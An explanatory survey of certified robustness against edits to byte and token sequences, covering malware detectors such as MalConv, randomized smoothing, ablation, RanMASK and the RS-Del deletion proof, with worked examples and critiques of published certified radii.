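# Certified robustness to sparse edits and deletions in byte and token sequences

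## What a guarantee against a bounded number of edits says

A classifier has certified robustness at a particular input if there is a proof that no change to that input within a stated limit can alter the verdict. Most of the early work dealt with images, where the limit is a small total shift in pixel brightness. Files, texts and prompts are sequences of discrete elements (bytes, words, or tokens, which are the word fragments that language models process). An attacker alters them by inserting, deleting or overwriting elements, so the natural limit is a number of edits. For example, a proof might cover every file within 100 byte edits of a given program.

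Much of this research concerns Windows malware. Its writers benefit directly when a detector classifies it as harmless, and they can edit the file however they like before distributing it.

### Windows programs and their detectors

Dynamic analysis runs a suspect program in an instrumented environment and records its behaviour. This takes a lot of computing resources, and some malware behaves differently when observed. Static analysis examines only the file.

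That file follows the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial EXEmples*. It opens with a DOS header and a short stub, both left over from older Microsoft systems. Modern Windows needs only two items from the DOS header: the two-byte signature "MZ" and a four-byte number that points to the PE header. The PE header records facts such as the processor type. The "optional header" comes next. It is mandatory for programs despite its name and specifies how Windows should load the file into memory. A section table then lists where each section lies, and the sections themselves hold code, data and resources such as icons. Each section must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, so zeros often pad the gaps. Some files carry extra bytes, called an overlay, after the last section. Windows ignores the overlay when it loads the program,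 as Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) note in *EXE-Bench*, but a detector that reads the whole file does not.

One such detector is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* to classify programs of up to about two million bytes without hand-made features. The network first converts each byte value into a short list of learned numbers. It then applies 128 pattern filters to successive windows of 500 bytes, keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and computes a score from those 128 responses. Trained on two million files, it reached 94.0% and 90.9% accuracy on two test sets, with the malicious and benign classes given equal weight. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes later detectors built on Transformers, the architecture behind language models, but most certified detectors still use MalConv.

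It is also easy to fool. One likely reason, which Demetrio and colleagues pass on, is that only the strongest responses count, so a block of well-chosen bytes anywhere in the file can draw stronger responses than the program itself.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it and counting the successful attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing. Defences tested only this way have a poor record. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that attackers had beaten six of nine defences accepted at one major 2018 conference months before it took place, and broke another thirteen soon after.

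A certificate covers a set of inputs instead of a list of attacks. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the input and *N*(*x*) for a neighbourhood of *x*, meaning all the inputs that an attacker could turn it into under the stated limit. A certificate at *x* is a proof that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*).

The guarantee holds however the attacker finds *x*′. Huang and colleagues' proof covers even an attacker who knows the whole model and certification scheme and has unlimited computing power. But the equation can hold when *f*(*x*) is wrong, so a classifier that labels every file harmless has a perfect certificate for every file.

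Attacks give an upper bound on a detector's robustness, and proofs give a lower bound (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). Suppose a detector flags 100 malicious files, known attacks within the edit limit fail on 80 of them, and 50 have certificates. The detector is then robust on between 50 and 80 files. For the 30 files with neither a successful attack nor a certificate, either a better attack exists or the proof technique is too loose to show that none does, so a missing certificate is not evidence of weakness.

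Complete methods would settle those 30 cases, but complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Large models have to rely on conservative certification, which either issues a certificate or gives no verdict.

### Counting edits

How useful a certificate is depends on the neighbourhood it covers, which in turn depends on how one counts changes. The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and it also applies when the lengths differ.

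Take a string of ten bytes (a byte is a number from 0 to 255) and insert the value 7 at the front:

```
before:  10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90 100
after:    7  10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90 100
```

The Levenshtein distance between the two strings is 1, and the Hamming distance is undefined because the second string is longer. If a detector accepts only ten bytes and cuts off the last one, the strings differ at all ten positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2 (one insertion, one deletion). If the 7 had been inserted after the fifth byte, five positions would differ. Real files contain long runs of zeros, so some shifted bytes land on equal ones, but inserting a single byte near the start of a large program can still change hundreds of thousands of positions, far more than a certificate for 100 substitutions covers.

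A Levenshtein certificate of radius 100 includes the Hamming certificate of radius 100. When two sequences have the same length, their Levenshtein distance is never larger than their Hamming distance, because substituting one symbol at each differing position turns one sequence into the other.

Some proofs cover narrower kinds of change. A patch attack overwrites one contiguous block. A three-byte patch fits in 8 places in the ten-byte string, but an attacker who can pick any three positions has 120 choices, so a proof against patches of a given length does not extend to the same number of scattered changes. An appended block adds bytes at the end, and each byte counts as one insertion. For the many detectors that pad short files to a fixed length, however, the appended bytes replace padding symbols and so count as substitutions.

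The distances used in image research do not suit bytes, because they are norms on real-valued vectors and measure how far each value moves. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a budget of 1.0 in the Euclidean norm allows an attacker to change one pixel by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. That makes sense for brightness, but on Intel processors the byte 116 can stand for the instruction "jump if equal" and 117 for "jump if not equal", so the smallest possible numerical change can reverse a condition in the program. Raff and colleagues gave MalConv a learned conversion of bytes because raw values would imply that neighbouring numbers have similar meanings. Huang and colleagues add that a real-valued neighbourhood contains many points that are not files, since no byte has a value such as 77.91, and that it leaves out every sequence of a different length.

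### Why nobody can check every neighbour

Bytes take only 256 values, so the neighbourhood is finite and one could in principle run the classifier on every member. This would be quick for the ten-byte string, which has 5,366 neighbours at Levenshtein distance 1: 2,550 by substitution, 2,806 by insertion and 10 by deletion.

The number of files within a given edit radius grows rapidly with the radius. Replacing the bytes at 128 fixed positions with different values can produce 255¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, files. Huang and colleagues use this figure, which leaves out the choice of positions, as a lower bound on the queries that a brute-force certificate of radius 128 would need. They calculate that more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files lie within this radius of a 10-kilobyte file. Their own method certifies the same radius for some files using a few thousand queries.

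### Smoothing: a proof from a vote

The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for images. It runs an ordinary model, the base classifier, on many copies of the input, each altered at random. The smoothed classifier then outputs the class that the base classifier predicted most often. The alteration is random pixel noise for images, and for sequences it is either masking random positions (randomized ablation) or removing random elements (randomized deletion).

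The vote leads to a proof because a few edits cannot show up in many copies. If each copy hides 99 of every 100 bytes at random, three overwritten bytes are all out of sight in about 97 copies out of 100, and in those copies the attacker has changed nothing. More generally, let *p* be the share of votes for the winning class and let Δ(*r*) be the largest drop in that share that *r* edits can cause. With two classes, the verdict is safe against *r* edits whenever

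*p* − Δ(*r*) > ½.

The main mathematical task in each method is to derive Δ(*r*) for each kind of alteration. The derivation doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so the classifier can be of any size or design. It does need to be trained on altered copies, because a model trained only on whole files tends to do badly on fragments. It must also be static, because a program with most of its bytes missing generally can't be run.

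Nobody can compute *p* exactly either, because a file of *n* bytes has 2ⁿ possible patterns of deletion. The certifier therefore estimates the share from a sample. It uses a first batch of copies to pick the likely winner and a second, fresh batch to estimate the winner's share. The second batch gives a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a chosen probability. Certifiers usually compute this bound with a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes.

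Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies for the first stage and 4,000 for the second, with an error probability α of 5%. If the classifier labels 3,600 of the 4,000 copies malicious, the observed share is 90% and the lower bound is about 89%. The certifier uses the lower bound in the inequality. If the classifier labels only 2,020 copies malicious, the observed share is 50.5% but the lower bound is about 49%. The majority could then be an accident of sampling, so the procedure abstains.

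When all *n* copies agree, the bound is still only the *n*-th root of α, or about 99.93% with 4,000 copies. This limits the radius that any file can get, however robust the classifier may be on that file. More copies raise the limit, but slowly.

Smoothing also takes time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph using 100,000 copies. A plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses the exact vote share. An attacker who stays within the certified limit may still push that share down to just above one half, where a classifier using a small sample will often abstain. The attacker has not obtained the opposite verdict, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the file.

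The 5% in this example is the chance that sampling leads the certifier to issue a false certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter α of 0.1%. Li and colleagues call certification with this kind of risk probabilistic, and they call it deterministic when a false certificate cannot occur. Chunk voting, which classifies contiguous pieces of a file separately and takes the majority verdict, involves no sampling and can give deterministic certificates.

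### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is the largest number of edits for which the method can issue a certificate at that input. It depends on the method as well as the classifier, so a sharper proof could give the same classifier a larger radius. Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least *r*. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. An invented test set of five files shows how these measures relate.

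| File | True class | Verdict | Certified radius | Counts at *r* = 0 | Counts at *r* = 50 | Counts at *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | malicious | 140 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | malicious | malicious | 60 | yes | yes | no |
| C | benign | benign | 20 | yes | no | no |
| D | malicious | benign | 90 | no | no | no |
| E | benign | benign | 0 | yes | no | no |

Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 0 are both 80%. Certified accuracy falls to 40% at radius 50, 20% at radius 100 and zero beyond 140. File D has a large radius but never counts towards certified accuracy, because its certified prediction is wrong. It does count towards the median certified radius, another common measure, which is 60 bytes here. A high median on its own can therefore make a detector that is often wrong look better than it is.

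Both accuracy figures count a missed virus and a false alarm as equally bad, but users do not. Most files on most computers are harmless, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 200 false alarms on a machine with 20,000 harmless programs. Huang and colleagues give the usual target as less than 0.1 to 1% and set their detectors to 0.5%. Ponte and colleagues set theirs to 1% but exempt the certifiable ones, reasoning that changing the output of a vote might interfere with its certificate. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the threshold of the base classifier before any votes are cast, so the proof still holds. Because of the exemption, Ponte and colleagues' accuracy figures for certified and ordinary detectors may be measured at different false-alarm rates.

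### Edits that break the program

Changing the "M" in the signature at the start of a PE file stops Windows from running it. No attacker wants that, but a certificate of radius 1 has to cover the change because it is a single edit. Most of the 10⁶⁰⁶ files around a 10-kilobyte program are presumably broken in similar ways.

Huang and colleagues argue that including edited files that no longer work does not weaken the guarantee. If the verdict is the same for every file within 128 edits, it is the same for the working malware among them. But the certificate covers more files than it needs to, and one restricted to working programs might hold for more edits. That restriction would require a definition of which edited files still do what the original did, which is hard to specify and even harder to build into a proof.

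The argument shows that a certificate is valid, meaning that the verdict is the same for every neighbour. That verdict can still be wrong for some neighbours, and with text it often is. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word and have opposite meanings. If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence correctly with a certified radius of one word, it must mislabel the second.

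## Masking random positions: randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) aims to protect image classifiers from an attacker who can change a few pixels to any colour. The proof does not depend on the positions being pixels, so it also holds for the bytes of a file.

To make each copy of a file with *d* positions for the vote, the procedure keeps a uniformly random set of *k* positions and overwrites the rest with a mask symbol. The bytes it keeps stay at their original positions. The mask must be different from every byte value. If it were zero, for example, the classifier could not tell masked positions from real zeros in the program.

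### From hidden edits to a certificate

Suppose an attacker overwrites *r* bytes, and the same randomly chosen positions are kept in the original file and the altered one. If those positions include none of the altered bytes, the two masked copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. A vote can therefore differ only when at least one altered byte is kept.

How often that happens is a matter of counting. Write C(*d*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *d*. Of these choices, C(*d* − *r*, *k*) avoid the altered bytes, so the probability of including at least one is

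Δ(*r*) = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*).

If a file has five positions and each masked copy keeps two, there are ten possible copies. When an attacker alters one position, six of the ten copies leave it out, so Δ(1) is 0.4. If all ten copies of the original file are labeled "malicious", at least six copies of the altered file are too, and the verdict doesn't change. If only nine are, the attack could reduce that number to five, which is a tie.

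For the general case, let *A* be the probability that a copy avoids the altered positions and gets the winning label, and *B* the probability that it includes at least one of them and gets the winning label. The vote share of the original is *p* = *A* + *B*. The attack can change only *B*, which is at most Δ(*r*) before the attack and at least zero after it, so the share drops by at most Δ(*r*). The winning label therefore keeps its majority if *p* − Δ(*r*) > ½, which is the general condition for a certificate.

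With more than two classes, a label can win with less than half the votes. Levine and Feizi therefore also give a margin condition, which requires the winner's share to exceed the runner-up's by more than 2Δ(*r*). With shares of 60% and 15%, this condition holds for any Δ below 22.5%, while keeping an absolute majority would require Δ below 10%. But to use the margin condition, the certifier must bound the shares of all the classes at once, which makes each bound looser when there are many classes.

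### What this gives for a file of 200,000 bytes

If each copy of a 200,000-byte file keeps 1,000 bytes (0.5%) and the attacker overwrites 100 bytes of the file, the probability that a copy keeps none of the overwritten bytes is about 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.61. Δ(100) is therefore about 0.39, and the certificate requires a vote share above 0.89.

A unanimous vote is the best any classifier can do, and it gives *p* = 1. The inequality then requires Δ(*r*) to be below one half, which holds up to *r* = 138 at this masking rate. A better base classifier cannot raise this limit, and sampling error lowers it slightly, to 137 with 4,000 copies.

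The only way to raise the ceiling is to mask more:

| Bytes kept of 200,000 | Share masked | Δ(100) | Vote share needed for *r* = 100 | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 1.00 | none is enough | 0 |
| 20,000 | 90% | 1.00 | none is enough | 6 |
| 2,000 | 99% | 0.63 | none is enough | 68 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.39 | 0.89 | 138 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 691 |

The ceiling is roughly 0.69 × *d*/*k*, so it depends on the fraction of bytes kept and barely on file size. At 99.5% masking, the ceiling is 138 bytes for both a 200,000-byte program and a two-million-byte one.

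Heavy masking leaves the base classifier with very little information. A copy that keeps 1,000 of a file's 200,000 bytes contains on average only about five pairs of neighbouring unmasked bytes, while many Intel instructions are several bytes long. A window of 500 bytes, the width of MalConv's filters, contains two or three unmasked bytes. The classifier can learn which byte values tend to occur in which part of a file, but it can rarely read an instruction.

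### Why the vote alone can't prove more

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that the bound is tight, which Levine and Feizi had not shown. A proof that uses only the vote shares and assumes nothing about the base classifier cannot certify a larger radius.

The reason is that, for any attack, some base classifier would lose every vote the attack can change. For example, 85% of the copies of the 200,000-byte file might get the label "malicious" before an attacker overwrites 100 bytes. The base classifier could output "malicious" for the 39% of copies that show at least one of those bytes in its original form and for another 46% that show none of them, but output "benign" whenever one of the attacker's new values is visible. The "malicious" vote would then fall from 85% for the original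 file to 46% for the altered one, which flips the verdict. A certificate based only on the 85% figure cannot rule out this classifier.

Such a classifier would be strange, since it must react to exactly the bytes that the attacker picks. Knowing how the real classifier works could therefore support larger certificates, and Jia and colleagues suggest this as future work. Lee, Yuan and colleagues had already derived such certificates for decision trees in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

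### Random replacement, and the results on images

Lee and colleagues' general method was the closest predecessor of randomized ablation. It keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random, rather than with a mask. To bound how much altering the input can change the vote, they group all possible randomized copies by how much more likely each is to come from the original input than from the altered one, then find the worst base classifier consistent with the observed vote.

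Their bound is also tight, but the base classifier can't distinguish original values from random replacements. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information this loses for an image of 150,528 colour values. To certify robustness to one altered value with a vote share of 59.6%, random replacement can keep 10% of the values and ablation 9.6%. Yet if all images were equally likely, the ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and the copy with random replacements only about 51,000.

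This difference raised the median certified radius on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, from 4 pixels to 8. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median rose from a single colour value to 16 whole pixels. Levine and Feizi count a misclassified image as not certified at any radius, so their median is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

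The best setting for MNIST kept 45 pixels, classified 96.7% of the digits correctly, and had a median certified radius of 8 pixels. Keeping only 5 pixels gave 32% accuracy, and keeping 100 gave 98.75% but reduced the median radius to 4. A published attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels before the smoothed classifier erred or abstained, so the true median robustness is between 8 and 31 pixels.

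Accuracy falls more on harder images. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, it fell from 93% to 78%, with a median radius of 7 pixels. On ImageNet it fell from 76% to 61%. Among the ImageNet pictures with a certificate for the correct class, the median radius was 33 pixels. The formula allows at most 34 at that setting, so the masking rate limited the radius for these pictures.

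Jia and colleagues later refined the method by bounding the shares of all classes jointly, which modestly raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of one pixel, from 70.4% to 74.6%. They also extended the certificate to guarantee that the true label stays among the top few. On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of the pictures when an attacker could change five pixels. The other schemes they list for Hamming distance include one by Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) for sparse data such as graphs.

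### Masking words: RanMASK

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied ablation to words and called the result RanMASK. Earlier certified defences for text assumed that the defender knew which synonyms the attacker would use, but RanMASK does not. It counts any replacement of a word, including a misspelling, as one edit.

Texts differ in length, so RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words instead of keeping a fixed number. It uses the mask token that language models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in during pretraining. The base classifier is a RoBERTa model that Zeng and colleagues trained further on masked texts, so both stages of its training included masked input.

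They certified 1,000 texts each from AG News, a set of news items of about 43 words labeled by topic, and SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment.

| Collection | Words masked | Clean accuracy | Published median radius, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
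| SST2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| SST2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A news item usually contains many words that hint at its topic, and some remain visible even under heavy masking. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word such as "love", and the SST2 classifier did no better than guessing with 90% of the words masked.

The published radii appear to be one word too high. With 40% of the words masked, an altered word is visible in 60% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify one word, yet the table gives a median of 1. The discrepancy arises because the published procedure raises the radius step by step until the inequality fails, then returns the radius at which it failed instead of the one before. With this corrected, the best medians would be four words on AG News and one on SST2. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, reran RanMASK on AG News with 80% masking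 and got a median of 2, where Zeng and colleagues have 3, which fits this explanation.

There is a deeper problem with the proof as Zeng and colleagues apply it. They replace the condition with

*p* − β Δ(*r*) > ½,

where β is the share of winning votes among those copies of the original that show at least one of the positions to be altered. This is sound in itself, because the quantity *B* in the derivation above equals β Δ(*r*). But the attacker chooses the positions, so the proof needs the highest β that any choice can give. Zeng and colleagues average over random choices, find that the average is very close to *p*, and use *p* instead.

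This can fail for a text of ten words. If each copy keeps three words, there are 120 possible copies, and 36 of them include the first word. Suppose all 36 get the right label, as do 54 of the other 84. The vote share is 75% and Δ(1) is 0.3. RanMASK's condition gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525 and certifies the text against a change to one word. But an attacker who replaces the first word can make all 36 copies that include it get the wrong label, which leaves 54 correct votes out of 120, or 45%.

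Jia and colleagues' result implies that such cases must exist, since a condition with *p* in place of β depends only on the vote share. The shortcut does less harm when the vote is nearly unanimous. For a 43-word text with four words kept and five altered, it requires a vote share of 84%, while the valid bound requires 90%. *MaskPure* (2024), a variant of RanMASK, uses the same approximation and reports a median radius of one word with only 10% of the words masked, a result the valid bound rules out. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

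Zeng and colleagues also tested their classifiers against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. On AG News, it cut the accuracy of an unprotected RoBERTa model to 15.8%, while RanMASK with 90% masking scored 55.1%. The researchers point out that such figures can mislead. In another test on AG News, a version with only 5% masking, which has no certificate, reached 68.6% under TextFooler when it counted votes but only 13.2% when it averaged the base classifier's scores. TextFooler relies on small changes in the output to guide its search, and a nearly unanimous vote hides them.

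### Masking bytes in malware

Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, applied random masking to programs. They mask each byte independently with a fixed probability, using MalConv's padding symbol, and classify the program by a vote over 100 masked copies. They tried masking rates from 10% to 50% and chose 20%, which gave the best accuracy on their validation files.

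They claim no certificate, and none is possible at these masking rates. When 20% of the bytes are masked, an altered byte is visible in 80% of the copies, so the certified radius is zero for every file. Masking 50% would still not be enough to certify robustness to a single altered byte.

Their evidence is a set of attacks on malicious programs of up to one megabyte:

| What the attack changes | Programs attacked | Detected by plain MalConv | Detected with masking |
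|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a block of about 1,000 to 4,000 bytes and shifts the first section | 500 | 41–52% | 67–74% |
| Adds 10 or 100 sections of content from harmless programs | 500 | 36–56% | 66–79% |
| Opens and fills gaps inside the program | 100 | 14% | 81% |

Accuracy on unattacked test files was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for plain MalConv. Classifying one file took 3.4 seconds instead of 0.016. The gain against attacks is considerable, but it may not hold against an attack designed for masked copies. The attack that shifts the first section normally follows the detector's gradients. Voting makes these hard to compute, so Gibert and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead.

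Gibert and colleagues write on the project's web page that the improvement is slight and that attacks with very large payloads evade the defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls randomized smoothing ineffective against the strongest attacks on programs and uses chunk voting instead.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also tests a smoothed MalConv, but it corrupts 10% to 40% of the bytes at random and describes the resulting robustness as empirical. An attacker who chooses which bytes to change is much harder to defend against than random corruption.

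### One inserted byte

The certificate for masking compares the original and altered files position by position, so it holds only if the attacker does nothing but overwrite bytes. Because an insertion or deletion shifts every byte after it, a single one in the middle of a 200,000-byte program can count as nearly 100,000 alterations, and the certificate covers at most 138.

Zeng and colleagues argue that RanMASK can in theory cover inserted words if a blank symbol is added to the original wherever the attacker inserts a word, so that the positions line up again. But the certificate would then apply to the text with the blanks, and the defender doesn't know in advance where they should go. They concede that RanMASK gives no guarantee for deleted words. *CERT-ED*, by contrast, treats a single inserted word as enough to void any certificate of this kind.

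Malware authors commonly insert content to evade detectors, which Huang and colleagues give as a reason to look beyond Hamming distance. All three attacks on Gibert and colleagues' detector insert bytes. Masking 99.5% of each file would have made certificates possible, but they would not have covered these insertions.

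## Deleting random elements: how RS-Del proves its guarantee

To cover insertions and deletions as well, RS-Del (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2023) deletes bytes instead of masking them. It deletes each byte of the file independently with probability *p*, then joins the remaining bytes in their original order without marking the gaps.

```
original file:            10  20  30  40  50  60
file with a 7 inserted:    7  10  20  30  40  50  60
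possible copy of both:    20  50
```

The two files have different lengths and different bytes at every position they share, but deleting bytes from either one can leave the copy "20 50". From here on, *p* stands for the deletion probability and μ for the winning class's share of the vote. At *p* = 0.995, a copy of a 200,000-byte file contains about 1,000 bytes, usually between 940 and 1,060.

The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, even though the smoothing only deletes. Huang and colleagues explain that the random alteration only has to produce similar collections of copies from similar files, whether or not it imitates the attacker. Deletion does this by reducing files of different lengths to short sequences they have in common. Adding random insertions would make the copies longer and slower to classify.

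### What each kind of edit does to the vote

If the attacker inserts *r* bytes, a random copy of the attacked file loses all of them with probability *p*ʳ. The remaining bytes are then an ordinary random copy of the original file, and a share μ of such copies get the winning label. The new vote share is therefore at least *p*ʳμ, even if every copy that keeps an inserted byte gets a different label. With *p* = 0.995, μ = 0.999 and 100 inserted bytes, *p*ʳ is 0.606 and the vote share stays above 60.5%.

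An attacker who deletes *r* bytes has much less influence. A random copy of the shortened file looks exactly like a copy of the original from which those *r* bytes happened to vanish. The new vote is thus the old vote restricted to such copies, which make up a share *p*ʳ of the total. In the worst case, all of the original dissenting votes (a share 1 − μ) fall among them, and the new vote share is

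1 − (1 − μ) / *p*ʳ.

For 100 deleted bytes, this is still 99.8%. If nearly every copy of a file looks malicious, then nearly every copy that lacks some particular bytes also looks malicious.

A substitution removes one byte and adds another. After *r* substitutions, random deletion removes all the old bytes from a copy of the original with probability *p*ʳ, and all the new bytes from a copy of the attacked file with the same probability. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so the vote share drops by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. In the example, 100 substitutions leave at least 60.48%, slightly less than the 60.52% that remains after 100 insertions.

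### Why the usual proof does not work

These three cases do not cover an attacker who mixes edits. Proofs for randomized smoothing usually rely on Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result about statistical tests. As in Lee and colleagues' bound for random replacement, the certifier ranks the copies by how much more likely each is to come from the original than from the attacked file. The worst base classifier gives the winning label to copies from the top of this list down until it reaches the share μ.

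Making that list requires the probability of every possible copy under both files. With masking this is easy, because the visible positions of a copy show which random choice produced it. With deletion, many choices can produce the same copy. For a file of 100 zeros, about 17 trillion deletion patterns leave ten zeros. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later method whose deletion rate varies with the length of the text, gives this as the reason it cannot sort the copies by likelihood. The certifier would also have to repeat the calculation for every file within the edit radius.

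The difficulty comes from the order of the elements. Huang and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues used the Neyman-Pearson method to obtain a tight certificate against insertions, deletions and substitutions for point clouds, which are unordered sets of points in space.

### Matching copies through a common subsequence

RS-Del's proof avoids these probabilities by comparing deletion patterns instead of finished copies. It starts from a longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that one can obtain from both files by deleting elements. In this example the attacker deletes the 20 and adds two bytes at the end:

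```
original file:         10  20  30  40
attacked file:         10      30  40  50  60
common subsequence:    10      30  40
```

There are eight ways to keep some, all or none of the three common bytes while deleting everything else. Each corresponds to exactly one deletion pattern for the original and one for the attacked file, and the two patterns produce identical copies, so any base classifier must give both copies the same label.

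In each of the eight pairs, the pattern for the attacked file is *p* times as likely as the pattern for the original, because it deletes one more byte and keeps the same number. For example, getting the copy "10 40" from the original requires deleting two bytes and keeping two, while getting it from the attacked file requires deleting three and keeping two.

Now let *p* be 0.9 and μ be 0.98. The eight matched patterns have a total probability of 0.9 in the original, since they require only that the 20 is deleted. The other patterns have a total probability of 0.1, so they supply at most 0.1 of the 0.98 winning votes, and the matched patterns supply at least 0.88. In the attacked file the matched patterns are 0.9 times as likely, so they contribute at least 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792. Even if the attacker wins all the remaining copies, as the proof assumes, the original verdict still has at least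 79.2% of the vote.

The general argument is the same. If the attacker makes *i* insertions, *d* deletions and *s* substitutions, at least all but *d* + *s* of the original bytes survive in their original order and form a common subsequence. The attacked file is *i* − *d* bytes longer than the original. The new vote share is therefore at least

*p*ⁱ⁻ᵈ (μ − 1 + *p*ᵈ⁺ˢ).

The proof then looks for the worst mixture of *r* edits. Replacing a substitution with a deletion divides the bound by *p*, which raises it, and replacing a substitution with an insertion never lowers it. The worst case is therefore *r* substitutions, for which the bound is

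μ − 1 + *p*ʳ.

### The certified radius

Let ν be the vote share that the winning class needs to keep, which is one half in an ordinary two-class vote. The verdict is safe as long as μ − 1 + *p*ʳ is at least ν. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius in Levenshtein distance:

*r*\* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. An attacker who can make only some kinds of edits faces a certificate that is at least as large. The last column shows the radius for *p* = 0.995, μ = 0.999 and ν = 0.5.

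| What the attacker can do | Radius before rounding down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of edits | log(1 + ν − μ) / log *p* | 137 |
| Substitutions only | log(1 + ν − μ) / log *p* | 137 |
| Insertions only | log(ν / μ) / log *p* | 138 |
| Deletions only | log((1 − μ) / (1 − ν)) / log *p* | 1,239 |

The first two rows are equal because the worst mixture is all substitutions. Ruling out substitutions adds only one byte to the radius in this example, while restricting the attacker to deletions makes it nine times as large.

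In practice the certifier replaces μ with the lower confidence bound from its sample.

For classification with more than two classes, Huang and colleagues added a margin condition in *CERT-ED*, like the one for masking, that requires the winner's lead over the runner-up to exceed 2(1 − *p*ʳ). With shares of 60% and 15% and *p* = 0.995, this condition certifies 50 edits, while requiring the winner to keep an absolute majority certifies 21.

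### Which file the edits start from

The original table of radii in Huang and colleagues' paper lists the 1,239-byte case under insertions and the 138-byte case under deletions because the paper defines the neighbourhood by the edits that turn the attacked file *back* into the original. A byte the attacker inserts therefore counts as a deletion. A reader who takes "insertions" to mean the attacker's insertions would expect protection against 1,239 inserted bytes when the proof covers only 138. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's description of the attacker counts edits from the original to the attacked file. The radius for all edits is unaffected because Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions.

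The reversed table makes sense if the certifier starts from the file it receives, which may already contain an attacker's changes, as *CERT-ED* describes the setting. Suppose 99.9% of a received program's copies look harmless. The larger radius then guarantees that the verdict would also have been "harmless" for any original that an attacker could have turned into this program by inserting up to 1,239 bytes. If the detector had recognised the original as malicious, the attacker would have needed more insertions than that to make 99.9% of the copies look harmless.

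Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) get this distinction wrong in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which uses the theorem to calibrate a test that needs less computation and wrongly approves only a small, controlled share of inputs. They correctly observe that insertion and deletion are inverses, but then count edits from the original text to the altered one while keeping the formulas for the opposite direction. With *p* = ½ and a unanimous vote, their formula for insertions implies that one new token cannot change a single vote. But the token survives in half of the copies, and a base classifier that reacts to it could change its label on all of those copies. Their guarantee for inserted tokens therefore holds for deleted tokens instead.

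### A longer radius for one class

Few attackers want a harmless program to look malicious, so a radius of 137 bytes is of little use for harmless files. RS-Del can shift protection to the malicious class by changing how many votes each class needs. If the detector flags a file whenever at least 5% of its copies look malicious, an attacker has to push the malicious share below 5%. But a harmless file then keeps its verdict only while more than 95% of its copies look harmless.

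These are the largest radii the formula allows at *p* = 0.995, assuming a unanimous vote and no sampling error:

| Share of copies needed to flag a file | Radius for malicious files | Radius for harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 276 | 57 |
| 10% | 459 | 21 |
| 5% | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 2 |

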